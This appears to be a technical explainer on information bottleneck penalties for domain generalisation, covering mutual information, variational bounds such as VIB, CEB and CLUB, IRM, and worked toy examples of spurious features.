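# Information bottleneck penalties under domain shift, and the reliability of mutual-information estimates

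## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and domain shift

An information bottleneck penalty is a term added to the loss that a machine-learning model minimises during training. It decreases as the model's internal features carry less information about the input, while the rest of the loss decreases as the model predicts labels better. Researchers have explored such penalties as a possible remedy for domain shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on, such as X-rays from a different hospital.

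*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a classifier trained on photographs that show most cows on green pasture and most camels in the desert. The classifier gets a low training error by labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, and then fails on a cow at a sandy beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same everywhere. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training photographs through a relation that doesn't hold elsewhere. The hope is that a limit on information would make the model drop the background and keep the shape, but whether it should do so depends on what "information" measures.

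### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable Y is the average surprise at its outcomes:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

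I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Mutual information is symmetric and never negative. It is zero only when the variables are independent, according to *Information Theory*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

Suppose coin A is fair and coin B lands the same way as A nine times in ten. On its own, B is also fair, so its entropy is 0.693 nats. Once A is known, B's two outcomes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the remaining entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. The mutual information is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This is only a little over half of B's entropy, even though a guess based on A would be right 90% of the time.

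The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

It is the extra surprise of someone who expects q when the outcomes in fact follow p. It is zero only if p and q are equal, and the order matters. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) the divergence is 0.368 nats; in the other direction it is 0.511. The 0.368 is no coincidence. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between what one expects of a variable after seeing the other and what one expected before:

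I(X;Z) = average over x of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z))

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses this identity often, and most practical penalties start from it. The model defines p(z|x), but p(z) is an average over all possible inputs and is rarely computable.

### What a representation keeps

Now let X be a photograph, Y its label and Z the representation, meaning the features that an encoder computes from X and hands to a classifier. The encoder works from X alone, perhaps with some random noise, and has no other access to Y. It follows that

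I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data processing inequality: computation can lose information about the label but cannot create any.

The same condition splits I(X;Z) into two parts. One can write the information that Z carries about the pair (X,Y) in either order, as I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) or as I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y). Once X is known, Y adds nothing about Z, so I(Z;Y|X) is zero, and what remains is the chain rule in the form that matters here:

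I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

In *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) call I(Z;Y) predictive information and I(X;Z|Y) superfluous information. Superfluous information is what Z still reveals about the photograph X once the label Y is known.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy version of the cows and camels with two binary features, shape and background. Shape determines the label, and background agrees with shape with a probability p that varies between domains. If p is 0.9 and the two animals are equally common, shape and background have the same joint distribution as the two coins. Four possible representations then compare as follows, in nats.

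| Z contains | Total, I(X;Z) | Predictive, I(Z;Y) | Superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Shape only | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Shape and background | 1.018 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

Shape and background have the same total information, I(X;Z), so a cap on that total cannot distinguish between them, and only the label term does. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this in general by constructing encoders with the same total but different splits. It proposes keeping the penalty on the total and adding another on the information that remains within each group of labels.

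The background's 0.368 nats count as predictive because they predict the label in this domain, but that relationship can change in another. The background carries 0.193 nats where p is 0.8 and none where p is 0.5. Where p is 0.1, it carries 0.368 nats again, but the rule "grass means cow" is wrong nine times in ten. Mutual information stays the same when a variable's values are relabeled, so it cannot distinguish a correlation from its reverse.

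### The bottleneck objective

The original bottleneck had nothing to do with domain shift. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of the relevant part of a signal. A recording of speech has far more entropy than a transcript of the words, so if only the words matter, one can compress the recording much further than a faithful copy of the sound would allow. A second variable, here the transcript, settles what is relevant. In the notation above, their method looks for the encoder that minimises

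I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The coefficient β sets how much weight information about the label gets relative to compression of the input. At β = 0, the best encoder maps every input to the same point. As β grows towards infinity, the encoder keeps finer detail. The tutorial *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) states the same problem as a constrained minimization of I(X;Z), in which the encoder must keep at least a certain amount of information about the label.

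The ideal result of this trade-off is a minimal sufficient representation. Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information X contains about the label, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z). All sufficient representations have the same predictive information, so by the chain rule the minimal one has the least superfluous information. In the toy example, the minimal sufficient representation is shape alone.

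Achille and Soatto write the objective the other way round, as a loss to minimise:

H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z)

The data fix H(Y), so lowering H(Y|Z) is the same as raising I(Z;Y). But β now multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means stronger compression, the opposite of its effect in the 1999 paper. Penalties for neural networks generally also put β on the compression term.

With the toy numbers, shape alone scores 0.693β, shape with background scores 1.018β, background alone scores 0.325 + 0.693β, and the empty representation scores 0.693. Shape alone has the lowest, and so best, score for any β between 0 and 1. At β = 0, shape alone and shape with background tie, so ordinary training does not favor either. Above 1, the empty representation has the lowest score, and the classifier can only guess.

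This arithmetic was easy because the full joint distribution was known. Tishby and colleagues give an iterative algorithm for that case when the variables take finitely many values. For complicated distributions, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy say an exact solution seems impossible even numerically, especially with only samples. They also describe a problem specific to neural networks. If a network computes Z from X without noise, using a smooth activation function such as tanh, I(X;Z) equals either H(X) or infinity whatever the weights are. Changing the weights therefore doesn't reduce a penalty on I(X;Z) unless the encoder adds noise.

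### Kinds of shift

No method can work without some assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the images stay the same but every label flips, and nobody could detect the change from the images. The standard assumptions differ in which part of the joint distribution p(x,y) changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, the new photographs show more beaches, but any given photograph would still get the same label. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not, as when camels become more common but look the same. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, as it would if the people labelling the new photographs counted llamas as camels.

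Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, turn part of this into a sum. Let D mark whether an example belongs to the training or the test data. Then

I(X,Y;D) = I(X;D) + I(Y;D|X)

where the left side measures the whole shift, I(X;D) the covariate shift and I(Y;D|X) the concept shift. The same sum applies to a representation, with Z in place of X, and there the toy example gives an odd result. Suppose half the data come from a training domain with p = 0.9 and half from a test domain with p = 0.1. The whole shift is 0.368 nats. For a model that uses the full photograph, all of it is covariate shift, because shape settles the label in both domains. For a model that uses only the background, all of it is concept shift: grass and sand are as common as before, but what they imply about the animal has reversed. For a model that uses only shape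 there is no shift at all. So the kind of shift a classifier faces depends on the features it receives, and this is why people look for a solution in the representation.

How much is known about the new domain also matters. In domain adaptation, the training set includes unlabelled examples from the target domain. These allow corrections such as giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target, or learning features whose distribution is the same in both domains. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching distributions can enforce the wrong invariance. If the new domain has more camels, the distribution of shapes should differ. Domain generalisation is harder because the model is trained on several source domains without any target data before deployment. Most claims that bottleneck penalties help under shift concern this setting.

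### ERM and IRM

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the examples from all domains and minimises the average loss, which is sensible if future examples come from the same pool. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, cows stand on pasture 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in another. Pooling the domains in equal numbers gives 85%, which hides the difference between them. The same paper gives a small regression example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The variance of the noise in X₁ and Y is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A least-squares fit on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, because X₂ predicts Y with less noise than X₁ does. A fit on X₁ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both. If something in a new domain then sets X₂ to an arbitrary value, the error of the fit on both variables has no upper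 limit.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the differences between domains that pooling throws away. It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain. With Φ for the encoder, w for the classifier and R_d for the average loss in domain d, the problem is

minimise Σ_d R_d(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_d(v∘Φ) for every training domain d

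Without the constraint, and with equally weighted domains, the objective reduces to ERM. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the best classifier outputs the probability of the label given the features. If camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, the probability of "cow" given grass is 0.8 in one domain and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier based on the background is best in both. The best classifier based on shape is the same in every domain.

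The constraint rules out classifiers that use only the background, but not those that use both shape and background. Ahuja and colleagues show that when shape determines the label, many classifiers that give the background some weight make no training errors in any domain and so satisfy the constraint for the error rate. Adding training domains does not rule out these classifiers, and a background value far outside the training range can change their output. Dropping the background reduces I(X;Z) from 1.018 to 0.693 nats without losing any information about the label, so Ahuja and colleagues add a bottleneck term to IRM.

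The bottleneck also has a simpler appeal, with or without IRM, because a model that discards more of its input has fewer ways to fail. If the background never reaches the classifier, for example, a new background cannot change the answer. The penalty on its own also requires no domain labels, but without them it cannot separate lasting relations from temporary ones. In the toy example, the penalty favored shape because shape predicted the label perfectly. If the animals were blurred, the grass would add information about the label, and a model trained with a mild penalty would keep it. In their analysis of distribution shifts, Federici and colleagues point out that where p(y|x) itself changes, a representation has to discard something to reduce the concept shift, but discarding the wrong thing can increase it. The claim to be tested is that compression tends to remove the features that fail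 in a new domain rather than the ones that last.

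## How the penalties are turned into training losses

Outside toy examples, a usable loss has to replace the unknown distributions with fixed or trainable ones. Each replacement raises or lowers the value of the penalty, and the direction matters. If training reduces an upper bound on I(X;Z) to 0.1 nats, then I(X;Z) is at most 0.1 nats, but if it only reduces a lower bound to 0.1 nats, I(X;Z) could still be any larger value.

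### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) derived the VIB loss, which most later penalties adapt, in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. They started from the objective H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) and replaced one unknown distribution in each term.

In the label term the unknown is p(y|z), the true probability of each label given the features. VIB puts a classifier q(y|z) in its place. The classifier's cross-entropy loss then splits into two parts:

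average of −ln q(y|z) = H(Y|Z) + average over z of KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))

The KL term is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Y|Z), and H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on the predictive information, I(Z;Y). Ordinary classification training therefore already raises this bound. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) uses the same split to point out that the loss can fall either because the features carry more information about the label or because the classifier has become better at predicting the label from them.

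In the compression term the unknown is p(z), the distribution of features over all possible inputs. VIB replaces it with a simple distribution r(z). For any x and z,

ln [p(z|x)/r(z)] = ln [p(z|x)/p(z)] + ln [p(z)/r(z)]

and averaging both sides gives the rate:

average over x of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

The rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and it is exact when r(z) equals p(z). *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). The bound requires a formula for p(z|x), which most lower bounds do not. VIB has one because its designers choose the form of the encoder.

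The full VIB loss is cross-entropy plus β times the rate. Cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z) and the rate is at least I(X;Z), so the loss is never below the original objective, H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z), and a low loss guarantees a low value of that objective. This guarantee applies only to the distribution used to compute the averages, which in practice is the training set, so the objective can still be high on a test domain.

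### Why the encoder needs noise

The rate also requires a random encoder, since I(X;Z) does not depend on the weights of a noiseless network with activations such as tanh. Earlier studies of such networks reported values that changed during training, but *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that these studies first rounded each neuron's output into bins, so they measured the information in the rounded outputs.

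In VIB the encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every coordinate of Z, and Z is drawn at random from the Gaussian they define. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Alemi and colleagues used 256 coordinates, so the encoder had 512 outputs. Their r(z) was a fixed standard normal distribution, and their classifier was a logistic regression.

Random draws cause a difficulty for training, because one cannot differentiate a draw with respect to the network's weights. The reparametrisation trick gets around this by drawing ε from a standard normal distribution and computing

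z = μ(x) + σ(x) ε

The randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on the weights, and the gradient passes through μ and σ as usual. One draw per example is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient. With a standard normal r(z), the rate needs no sampling over z at all, because each coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Suppose an input takes two equally likely values, and the encoder maps them to means of +1 and −1 with σ = 0.5. The rate is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats. But the input's entropy is only 0.693 nats, so Z cannot carry 0.818 nats about it. Numerical integration puts I(X;Z) at 0.633 nats. The remaining 0.185 nats is KL(p(z)‖r(z)), the mismatch between the two-humped p(z) and the single-humped r(z).

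Choosing a better Gaussian hardly helps here. Even the best one, with variance 1.25, gives a rate of 0.805 nats. A mixture of two Gaussians would close the gap. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (2017) takes a similar approach. It computes an upper bound from the distances between the encodings of different inputs, and this bound becomes exact when the encodings form well-separated clusters. In this example the bound is 0.693 nats.

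Training also minimises the mismatch between p(z) and r(z), so an encoder can lower its rate by bringing p(z) closer to r(z) without discarding any information about the input. The rate is still an upper bound on I(X;Z), but a falling rate does not necessarily mean that I(X;Z) is falling.

Alemi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the learned representation can be far from minimal. Identifying one of ten digits requires at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats, yet their best MNIST models had a rate of roughly 7 to 69 nats (10 to 100 bits). As β approached zero, the learned noise also approached zero and the network became nearly deterministic. Once β rose above about 0.01, the error rate increased sharply.

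That last number is unexpected under the exact objective. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that when the label is a function of the input, as it is for most labelled images, a representation that copies the label is optimal for every β from 0 to 1. This is why shape had the best score over the same range in the toy example. Changing β within that range should therefore have no effect, so the sensitivity at 0.01 must come from the bounds, the restricted form of the encoder or the optimiser.

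Kolchinsky and colleagues' second caveat is that optimality in the bottleneck sense is no evidence that a partly compressed representation has kept something interesting. A representation that equals the label with probability α and a constant otherwise is just the label with random deletions, yet varying α gives an optimal trade-off between compression and prediction at every level of compression up to H(Y). These caveats are separate from the problem of infinite information, and adding noise to the encoder does not remove them.

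### The conditional entropy bottleneck

The rate has no natural target, because the right value depends on how much information the label requires. A rate of 5 nats could be nearly all superfluous or nearly all useful. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) therefore penalises only the superfluous part, I(X;Z|Y), whose ideal value is always zero. This method is usually called CEB.

The derivation repeats the one for the rate with the label held fixed. The unknown distribution is now p(z|y), the distribution of features within a class, and a trainable q(z|y) replaces it. Fischer calls q(z|y) the backward encoder, because it goes from the label to the features. The result is

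average over x and y of KL(p(z|x)‖q(z|y)) = I(X;Z|Y) + average over y of KL(p(z|y)‖q(z|y))

Fischer calls the left side the residual information. It is an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y), and it is exact when q(z|y) matches the distribution of Z in each class. In the example with means at ±1, suppose each input is its own class. Two Gaussians centred at ±1 then match the classes perfectly, and the residual information is zero, as it should be, because the label determines the input. The rate for the same encoder was 0.818 nats.

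With exact quantities, CEB and the original bottleneck are the same objective with different coefficients. By the chain rule, I(X;Z) is I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), and substituting this into H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) gives, for β below 1, the same optimum as

H(Y|Z) + [β/(1−β)] I(X;Z|Y)

The two methods differ only when bounds replace the exact terms. VIB has to fit one distribution, r(z), to the features of all classes together, while CEB fits one per class, which is easier when each class forms a single cluster. Fischer gives another reason to expect VIB's approximation to be looser: r(z) gets information about the labels only indirectly, through the encoder.

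The backward encoder q(z|y) can be fixed instead of learned. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* by Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) centres it on a fixed text embedding of the class name from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Features and embeddings are directions on a sphere, and with the spread of both distributions held constant, the penalty decreases as an image's features turn towards the embedding of its class. Lyou and colleagues argue that a standard normal r(z) gives no information about which features to keep, and that a distribution learned from source images can inherit the biases of those images. The bound remains valid with a fixed q(z|y), but it becomes looser the further the text embedding is from the true centre of the class.

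### Variance as a stand-in for entropy

Both penalties require a density for the encoder and a second distribution to compare it with. Other penalties take less compute and use only the spread of the features.

Mutual information can be written as I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X). If the noise is fixed, the second term is constant, so lowering the entropy of Z lowers the information. But for continuous features, H is differential entropy, which has no lower limit. Halving every feature reduces this entropy by 0.693 nats per coordinate, and the next layer can undo the change by doubling its weights. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, warn that naively minimising the entropy ends with activations too close to zero for the computer's number format to represent.

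Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise with variance 1/(2πe), about 0.059, to each feature. Noise of this size has a differential entropy of exactly zero. The entropy of the noisy features then cannot be negative, and

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ H(Z|Y) ≤ H(Z)

as for discrete variables. Shrinking the features no longer comes free, because the noise stays the same size and eventually drowns them.

The entropies on the right are still hard to compute. But the Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with a given variance v, ½ ln(2πe v), so the measured variance of each feature gives an upper bound. Since ln v ≤ v − 1, half the variance plus a constant is a looser upper bound. Kirsch and colleagues' loss is cross-entropy plus γ times the average squared length of the noisy feature vector, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. It requires no second network, and they used it to train standard image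 classifiers.

Ahuja and colleagues built their penalty for domain shift on this argument. Their combined method, IB-IRM, minimises

Σ_d [R_d + λ ‖gradient_d‖² + γ Var(Φ)]

The gradient term is a practical substitute for the IRM constraint. It is the slope of domain d's loss with respect to a factor that multiplies the model's output, evaluated at a factor of 1, and it vanishes when no small rescaling would improve the fit in that domain. Without this term, the method is IB-ERM. The variance term comes from two successive upper bounds. The average entropy within domains is at most the entropy of the pooled data, which is at most that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The second step then drops the logarithm and keeps only the variance. In the linear analysis, Φ is the model's output, so no later layer can scale it back up. On hidden features without added noise, a smaller variance would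 give no information about I(X;Z).

When the noise is fixed, the Gaussian bound on I(X;Z) equals the VIB rate with the best Gaussian r(z). For example, with means at ±1 and σ = 0.5, the variance of Z is 1.25, and both equal ½ ln(1.25/0.25) = 0.805 nats.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, derive the corresponding bound for superfluous information. They wanted to explain why networks compress late in training, but the formula could also serve as a penalty. Let C_y be the covariance matrix of the noiseless features within class y, and add independent noise of variance σ² to each coordinate. Then

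I(X;Z|Y) ≤ ½ average over y of ln det(I + C_y/σ²)

where I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. The bound is exact if the noisy features in each class are Gaussian. It is what CEB's residual would be for the same noise and the best Gaussian q(z|y). Sakamoto and Sato also give a looser version without the determinant, which is the total within-class variance divided by 2σ².

The choice of noise strongly affects these numbers. Suppose an encoder puts the toy example's shape and background on separate axes, each as ±1, with background agreeing with shape 90% of the time. The within-class variance is 0.36, all of it from the background. With σ = 0.5, the determinant bound is 0.446 nats and the variance bound is 0.72 nats. With σ = 0.1, they are 1.81 and 18 nats. The true value cannot exceed 0.325 nats in either case, because that is the uncertainty about the background that remains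 once the shape is known. The variance bound is therefore useless as an estimate of information at low noise, but it may still be fine as a training loss, since Sakamoto and Sato prove that reducing the within-class variance of any coordinate always lowers both bounds.

### Penalties that use domain labels

None of the information penalties so far uses domain labels, though IRM's gradient term does. When the training data come with domain labels D, we can also compute I(Z;D) and I(Y;D|Z). I(Z;D) measures how much information the features contain about the domain, and I(Y;D|Z) measures how much information the domain adds about the label once the features are known. The two behave differently in the toy example with two equally large training domains, where background agrees with shape 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The exact values, in nats and without noise, are as follows.

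| Z contains | I(X;Z) | I(X;Z∣Y) | I(Z;D) | I(Y;D∣Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 0.693 | 0.423 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Shape and background | 1.116 | 0.423 | 0.010 | 0 |

Penalising I(Z;D) is the older idea. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, by Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), writes the objective as maximising I(Z;Y) − λ I(Z;D), and names domain-adversarial training as the common way to implement it. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) adds a second classifier that tries to predict the domain from the features. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and this classifier leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. A single gradient step therefore trains the classifier to predict the domain and the encoder to make the domain harder to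 predict.

The domain classifier's cross-entropy is at least H(D|Z), by the same argument as for the label classifier. So H(D) minus that loss is a lower bound on I(Z;D), and the encoder is trained to lower this bound. Even an exact penalty on I(Z;D) would miss the spurious feature in the table. Grass and sand are equally common in both domains, so the background alone gives no information about which domain a photograph came from.

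*Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses domain labels to choose the comparison distribution. At each training step of its method, MetaVIB, one source domain is held out to stand in for the unseen domain. The other source domains supply both the distribution of classifier weights and the distribution q(z) used in the rate. The penalty is the KL divergence from q(z) to the encoding of an image from the held-out domain, which pushes that encoding toward the distribution predicted from the other domains.

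The published derivation gives an upper bound on I(X;Z), which holds if a single q(z) applies to all images, but the implemented loss uses a separate inferred distribution for each class. The loss therefore equals I(X;Z|Y) within the held-out domain plus the mismatch between that domain's class distributions and the predicted ones. This makes it an upper bound on superfluous information, as in CEB, and it can be lower than I(X;Z). In VIB the mismatch was an unwanted by-product of a poor r(z), but here it is an important part of the loss because it compares the domains.

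Li and colleagues' own method, the invariant information bottleneck (IIB), targets I(Y;D|Z). If this is zero, the relation between features and label is the same in every training domain, which is what IRM aims for. The full objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;D|Z) − β I(X;Z)

IIB needs the last term for the same reason that IRM needed a bottleneck. If Z encodes the background as well as the shape, I(Y;D|Z) stays at zero and only I(X;Z) rises.

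For the first and last terms IIB uses the VIB bounds. For the middle term it trains two label classifiers, one that sees only the features and one that also sees the domain. The conditional information is a difference of entropies,

I(Y;D|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|D,Z)

and IIB estimates it as the first classifier's loss minus the second's. Each loss is an upper bound on its own entropy. Subtracting one from the other leaves I(Y;D|Z) plus the first classifier's shortfall minus the second's, and this can come out too high or too low. Li and colleagues call the resulting objective a "tractable lower bound", which would hold if the domain-aware classifier were optimal. They appeal to the ability of neural networks to approximate any function, but that does not ensure that a given network, trained on limited data against a changing encoder, gets there.

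In the table, the signal for the background is 0.010 nats. If the domain-aware classifier fell short of the optimum by that much, the measured signal would be zero. If the other classifier did, the measured signal would double to 0.020 nats. The signal is larger when the domains disagree more, and would be 0.368 nats with agreement of 90% in one domain and 10% in the other.

### What a low value proves, and CLUB

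A lower bound on I(Z;D) can be far too low when the domain adversary is too simple. Suppose there are two equally common domains, and the encoder outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability for images from the first and 0 for images from the second. A logistic regression on this feature can do no better than assign each domain a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.693 nats and the estimated I(Z;D) is zero. But the feature's absolute value always identifies the domain, so the true I(Z;D) is 0.693 nats. The label classifier, or a later user of the features, may well be able to use the domain information that the adversary missed.

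*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that the bound is exact only when the trained distribution equals the true posterior, which here is the probability of each domain given the features. A mismatch is harmless when the aim is to increase information, because the true value is at least as high as the estimate. When the aim is to remove information, a mismatch makes the estimate too low, so the features appear to contain less domain information than they do. Adversarial training worsens this problem because its gradient moves the encoder towards features from which the current adversary predicts the domain poorly. Training a larger adversary from scratch on the final features is a useful check, but it can only detect remaining domain information, not prove that there is none.

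The upper bounds from earlier also limit the domain information in the representation. Z depends on the domain only through the input, so I(Z;D) is at most I(X;Z), which is at most the rate. This limit is rarely informative. Accurately classifying ten equally common classes requires a rate of at least 2.3 nats, but I(Z;D) can't exceed the entropy of the domains, which is only 1.1 nats for three equally common domains. CEB's residual is more useful because it bounds I(Z;D|Y), the domain information left within each class, and can in principle go to zero without harming the classifier.

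*CLUB* (2020) proposes an upper bound that applies to any pair of variables, here A and B:

CLUB = average over true pairs of ln p(b|a) − average over independent a and b of ln p(b|a)

The first term measures how well a predicts its own partner b, and the second how well it predicts a random one. To see that this is an upper bound, subtract I(A;B). What remains is the average over b of

ln p(b) − average over a of ln p(b|a)

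The remainder is never negative, because p(b) is the average of p(b|a) over a, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The bound can still be far above the true mutual information. For the encoder with means at ±1 and σ = 0.5, CLUB gives 4 nats, while the rate is 0.818 nats and the true mutual information is 0.633 nats.

The proof assumes that p(b|a) is known. For I(X;Z) it is, since it is the encoder, but for I(Z;D) a network q(b|a) has to learn it, and the estimate becomes

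I(A;B) + average over a of KL(p(b)‖q(b|a)) − average over a of KL(p(b|a)‖q(b|a))

This is an upper bound only if q is at least as close to the true conditional distribution as to the plain distribution of b, measured by these two divergences. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which applies CLUB to models that score another model's answers, states that the bound holds for any q. A q that ignores a is a counterexample, because both terms of CLUB are then equal and the estimate is zero however strongly A and B depend on each other. A failed adversary also gives a false estimate of zero. The encoder changes at every step, so a q that was accurate one step ago may no longer be. A low CLUB value is therefore weak evidence that A and B are close to independent, unless there is separate evidence that q fits the current features.

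## What theorems say about compression and transfer

Even if every quantity in the penalty is exact, so that a low I(X;Z) is not the product of a loose bound, whether the classifier works in a new domain depends on which information the encoder dropped. Several theorems give conditions under which the encoder drops the right information, and most of those conditions are about the data rather than the penalty.

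### Nuisances

Achille and Soatto's guarantee covers a nuisance N, such as lighting, which affects the photograph X but is independent of the label Y. If Z is sufficient, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The proof starts from the data processing inequality. Z depends on N and Y only through X, so I(Z;N,Y) is at most I(X;Z). The chain rule splits I(Z;N,Y) into I(Z;Y) + I(Z;N|Y), and I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y) because Z is sufficient. Therefore I(Z;N|Y) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y). When N and Y are independent, I(Z;N) is at most I(Z;N|Y), which gives the bound I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

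The right side is the superfluous information in a sufficient Z. Removing it therefore removes all information about every nuisance, including unlisted ones, and the proof doesn't require domain labels or a linear model. In the toy example of shape and background, the background is a nuisance when p = 0.5. A representation with both features then contains 1.386 nats, of which 0.693 are needed to predict the label. The other 0.693 nats equal the information Z contains about the background.

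At p = 0.9 the background is a spurious feature, and the bound no longer applies. With both features in Z, the right side is 1.018 − 0.693 = 0.325 nats, yet Z still reveals all 0.693 nats of the background. The last step of the proof has failed. For an N that correlates with the label, the same steps give only

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) + I(N;Y)

The extra term is 0.368 nats here, which makes the bound correct again, but it doesn't involve Z, so compression can't lower it. We also wouldn't want I(Z;N) to reach zero. We want a representation of shape alone, and that representation still carries 0.368 nats about the background because cows usually stand on grass. I(Z;N) is therefore the wrong quantity to track for spurious features, and the guarantee depends entirely on N being independent of Y.

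### Two bits and an XOR

Ahuja and colleagues use the toy example to show what compression can do about a spurious feature. Code shape and background as 0 or 1, and let a linear classifier answer "cow" when

w₁ · shape + w₂ · background ≥ ½ (w₁ + w₂)

Any weights with w₁ > |w₂| classify all four combinations correctly, but the resulting classifiers can disagree on background values not seen in training. Only w₂ = 0 classifies correctly on every background. With weights 1 and 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.75, so a camel (shape 0) on a background of 3 scores 1.5 and is classified as a cow.

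The bottleneck leads to w₂ = 0, since encoding shape alone takes 0.693 nats and encoding both features takes 1.018, but this works only because shape predicts the label perfectly. In a second example from the same paper, the invariant features are two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂. The label is their XOR (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), flipped with a probability q that is the same in every domain. A spurious bit, X₃, is a copy of this noisy label, flipped again with a probability c that varies between domains. If c is below q in training, X₃ predicts the label better than X₁ and X₂ do. X₃ also takes fewer nats to encode, 0.693 against 1.386 for X₁ and X₂ together, so compression favors it.

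The invariant features use twice as many nats as X₃ only if the encoder can do no more than pass bits on. A neural network could compute the XOR and pass on a single bit, which would use the same 0.693 nats as X₃. The objective still wouldn't favor the invariant features at q = 0.25 and c = 0.1, as the table shows. Its last column gives the concept shift of each representation if half of the data come from a test domain with c = 0.9.

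| Z contains | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(Y;D∣Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.386 | 0.131 | 0 |
| XOR of X₁ and X₂ | 0.693 | 0.131 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| XOR and X₃ | 1.304 | 0.417 | 0.286 |

Under the loss H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z), keeping the XOR bit alone never gives the lowest value. For β below about 0.08, the best of these representations keeps both the XOR and X₃. Between 0.08 and 0.53, the best one keeps X₃ and drops the XOR, and above that an empty Z is best. A moderate penalty therefore removes the feature that stays predictive across domains. The IRM constraint instead removes X₃ and keeps the XOR, because c differs between domains and no single classifier based on X₃ is optimal in all of them.

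Some data require both the IRM constraint and the bottleneck. Ahuja and colleagues construct a case with an invariant bit, a label that copies it with random flips, and two spurious bits, one a noisy copy of the invariant bit and the other a noisy copy of the label. The IRM constraint excludes the noisy copy of the label. It allows the noisy copy of the invariant bit, which adds no information about the label once the invariant bit is known and so does not change the optimal classifier. The bottleneck then removes that copy because it adds entropy without improving accuracy.

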